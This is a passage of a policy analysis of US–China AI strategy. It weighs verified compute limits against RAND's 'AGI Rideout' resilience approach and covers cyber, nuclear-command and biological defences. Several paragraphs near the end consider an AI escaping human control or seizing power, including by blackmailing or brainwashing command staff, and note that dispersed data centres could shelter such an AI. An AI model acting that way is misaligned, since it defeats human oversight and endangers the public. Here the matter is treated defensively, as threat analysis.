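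China's concern may still be sincere. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory and policy, has published a warning about an intelligence explosion. But publishing a warning is a much smaller commitment than offering to accept foreign inspectors.

| What a verified limit needs | MIRI's draft | What the governments had agreed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A line | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models | No line |
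| A count of chips | A register within 120 days | No count |
| Access for the other side | Inspectors and monitoring at data centres | Talks, with an exchange of testing methods expected |
| A response to violations | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | A channel for reporting incidents |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A limit on training is not realistic there, but the two governments could take the smaller step of exchanging lists of their largest data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one option, starting such a register with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and adding smaller ones in stages. Each country's spies can already find sites that big, so the lists would reveal few secrets, and each side could check the other's list against what it already knew.

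## Can a state stay safe without stopping its rival?

The United States can protect its own power grid and data centres without China's agreement, which it would need for a shared limit on AI. In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller, of RAND, proposed a strategy of self-protection called AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and still being able to hit back. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to ride out the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes.

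Rideout aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It is not a plan for winning the race or slowing anyone down.

### What Rideout involves

Frelinger and Mueller worry about a race driven by the belief that the first country with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That belief can do harm even if it is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how Washington should respond to AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

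Rideout is inspired by the Cold War shift to nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. The first of its two parts is to make the American AI industry harder to disable. Mueller listed ways to do this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, including keeping spare capacity in allied countries and not depending on any single site.

The second part is to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons quickly enough that the rival can't exploit them. According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller would give this work to a new Strategic AI Response Agency and a new intelligence centre for AI. The reviewer doubts that new bureaucracies would speed anything up. The reviewer also thinks it is contradictory for RAND to doubt that spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI when Rideout relies on them to spot dangerous new uses of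 AI.

The second complaint seems weaker than the first. Armed forces have to test and practise with a new weapon, so it is often easier to spot than progress inside a laboratory. And a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary countermeasure, whereas under MAIM it could lead to an unnecessary war.

Mazarr proposes a broader version, "Resilient Equilibrium", which combines hardening, better intelligence and continued investment in AI with a promise not to attack the other side's AI. His plan would prepare all of society, for instance by training people to keep essential services going when computers fail.

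### How hardening could calm a race

Rideout is deterrence by denial in the strict sense. The rival keeps its AI and can improve it as fast as it likes, but gains less by attacking with it. In the earlier formula for an attacker's expected gain, *pG* − *C* − *rH*, hardening lowers *p*, the chance of success, and quick recovery lowers *G*, the value of succeeding. The attacker in that example had a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 10, at a cost of 2, for an expected gain of 4. If quick recovery cut the prize to 3, the attacker would expect to lose 0.2, even with the same 60% chance of success.

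Hardening is less likely to deter attacks when the attacker loses little by trying. Suppose it also cut a cyberattack's chance of success to 10%, but the attacker lost only 0.1 by launching it. The attacker would still expect to gain 0.2, so the defender would have to expect attempts and be ready to survive them.

Good defences also make coming second less frightening. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 if each side considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If defences made a rival's victory half as bad, the leader could maintain a level of 0.6. Defences would also weaken the motive for sabotage, since a government that expects to survive a rival's AGI has less reason to risk war to prevent it.

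China could use this strategy too, and arguably needs it more, because it is behind the United States in AI and has a smaller nuclear arsenal. The United States would lose some leverage over a well-protected China, but Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack American data centres.

### A cyberattack on critical systems

If a rival's AI could find flaws in the software that runs American power stations, hospitals and banks, the obvious defence would be to find those flaws first. In 2026 AI proved good at this, as the makers of Firefox saw when they used Claude Mythos Preview.

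Fixing most of the flaws may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one. A defender with a 99% chance of fixing each of 100 flaws would probably miss at least one. The same arithmetic helps protect nuclear forces, because an attacker has to destroy every warhead.

Fist, Khan and colleagues describe one way around this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. AI could translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many errors in how programs use memory. The translation would remove whole classes of flaws without anyone having to find each one. This work could secure the most important open-source software before 2030.

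Another way is to catch intruders after they get in. British and American testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack to carry out, with 32 steps and no active defenders. If defenders had a 10% chance at each step of stopping an attacker who would otherwise succeed, only about 3% of attacks would reach the end. But an AI can keep trying, and 20 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. Defenders would need to learn from each failed attack, and operators would still need backups and manual controls.

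All this takes time. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. They expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. They propose Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to repair open-source code and give AI security tools to operators of critical infrastructure. The table shows how far hacking ability would advance over each period if the trend continued.

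| Period | Length | Growth in AI hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare for a Chinese model like Mythos | 4 months | 1.7 times |
| China's usual lag | 8 months | 3 times |
| Operation Patchlight | 3 years | About 150 times |

The last figure doesn't mean a repaired program would become 150 times easier to break into, because defenders' AI would improve too and each program has a limited number of flaws. But a repair effort designed around today's attacks would be out of date long before it finished.

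Installing repairs may take longer than finding flaws. Firefox can update itself, but a power station may run the same control software for years because shutting the station down to update it is expensive. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and the best American models can already turn many known browser flaws into working attacks. A rival with a similar model could exploit machines whose owners are slow to update them.

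### An attack on nuclear command

A rival that could silence American nuclear command for an hour might try to destroy missiles and bombers before a launch order got through. Even a small chance of success would be dangerous, as in Adler's example. Hardening would have to ensure that an order could still get through, or at least that no attacker could count on blocking it.

In that hour, the attacker would also have to track mobile launchers long enough to hit them and land an almost direct hit on every silo, as AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains. Silos have the fastest reaction times and the communications that are hardest to disrupt.

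Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests protecting launch orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. An AI can't deduce an unused random code, however clever it is, so it would have to steal the table. Crews could also load a missile's instructions before launch, leaving no later signal to hijack, though Fearon warns that this would be dangerous.

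Several channels for sending orders provide less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose a president can send an order through three channels, and an attacker has a 20% chance of blocking each. If the channels are independent, the chance of blocking all three is below 1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that one software flaw disables all of them, the chance of losing all three rises to almost 6%. Replacing the shared software would reduce that risk much more than adding a fourth channel that runs it, which would barely help.

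The defender has one clear advantage, which is that it can have its own best AI attack its systems as often as it likes. According to Rodriguez's summary, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have analysed AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, think an attacker can't test its malware on the real target and so can hardly be confident that it will work.

Some of these measures, such as printing code tables, could be quick, but others are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America's new missiles and submarines are due to serve until late in this century, so they will have to cope with AI that their designers never saw. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that Cold War deterrence survived partly because slow progress gave each side time to adapt to the other's new weapons. The United States might have been tempted to strike first if it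 had had modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. If research ran at ten times its old pace, a five-year upgrade to nuclear communications would have to withstand fifty years' worth of new attack methods.

### When Rideout would fail

Rideout suits a world where AI improves slowly or moderately fast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If so, defenders could deal with threats as they appeared. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is some evidence against this view but doesn't refute it.

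The strategy also holds up well if models leak. Outpacing and denial both become much less effective if a rival steals the best American model, whereas Rideout is designed for a rival whose model may be just as good. But it requires the two sides to be fairly close in AI capability, which is why Mazarr wants to keep investing in AI. Fist and colleagues' estimates imply that a country eight months behind would be searching its own software for flaws with an AI about a third as capable as the attacker's.

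RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads in AGI that fade from those that reinforce themselves. If the rival's lead reinforced itself, withstanding its arrival might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance", as the *Analytical Evaluation Report* puts it. An extreme superintelligence could also bypass the state's defences, for instance by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run a command system. Fearon admits he has no answer to this threat.

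Biology may be the first field in which defences fall behind. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders are short of factories and equipment, which take time to build. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, searching wastewater for new pathogens and stockpiling respirators. These measures would also help against terrorists. Fearon is slightly more concerned about terrorists than about states, because a state has to worry about infecting its own people.

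Rideout does little to prevent an AI from escaping human control, because it lets every country continue developing AI at full speed. Resilience could still limit the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) suggests that tougher infrastructure might also deter an AI from trying to seize power, by making its plans harder to carry out. Some ways of stopping such an AI could themselves be catastrophic, and a government would be more willing to use them if its people could survive the consequences. In RAND exercises on this danger, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began.

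Protecting the AI industry from a rival could also make an uncontrolled AI harder to stop. Dispersing and duplicating data centres would give the AI more places to run, and hardening them would make them more difficult to disable from outside.

### Is hardening worth it under any strategy?

Supporters of Rideout can answer that resilience is useful even if it can't defeat a superintelligence. A country that is outpacing its rival still has to protect its lead, and one that is denying its rival chips needs a way to use the time it gains. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that even small advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge if AI accidents become routine.

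Hardening could also make a verified limit easier to agree on, because a state would gain less by cheating. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, cutting the gain from cheating from 100 to 50 lowered the chance of detection that inspectors needed from 89% to about 33%. Only MAIM conflicts directly with part of Rideout, because under MAIM states would leave their data centres vulnerable.

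A more serious difficulty is that defences cost money and may slow AI progress. Mueller points out that a state pays for most defences in advance, and that companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. The anonymous reviewer says that Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but doubts that it is. Still, if hardening slowed American AI progress by 10% while China's pace stayed the same, a seven-month lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year and last almost six years. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for protection against a disaster, though a government convinced that superintelligence was only a year or two away might not want to lose even those few weeks.

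Strong defences can also look like preparation for a first strike. A missile shield is the clearest case. A shield that stopped 90% of incoming warheads would protect little against an attack with 100 of them, because about ten would get through. But if the shield's owner struck first, with a 99% chance of destroying each of those 100 weapons, the shield would raise its owner's chance of escaping retaliation from 37% to about 90%. China would have good reason to fear such a shield, even if the United States had built it purely for defence.

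Most of what Rideout recommends is less threatening. Mueller notes that protecting an AI industry from attack usually adds little offensive power. Beijing might still suspect that a country fortifying its data centres was preparing a final sprint to superintelligence. The bug-finding AI is more worrying, because it can find flaws in Chinese systems as well as American ones. Publishing repairs to open-source software would be more reassuring, since Chinese companies use much of the same code and could install them too.
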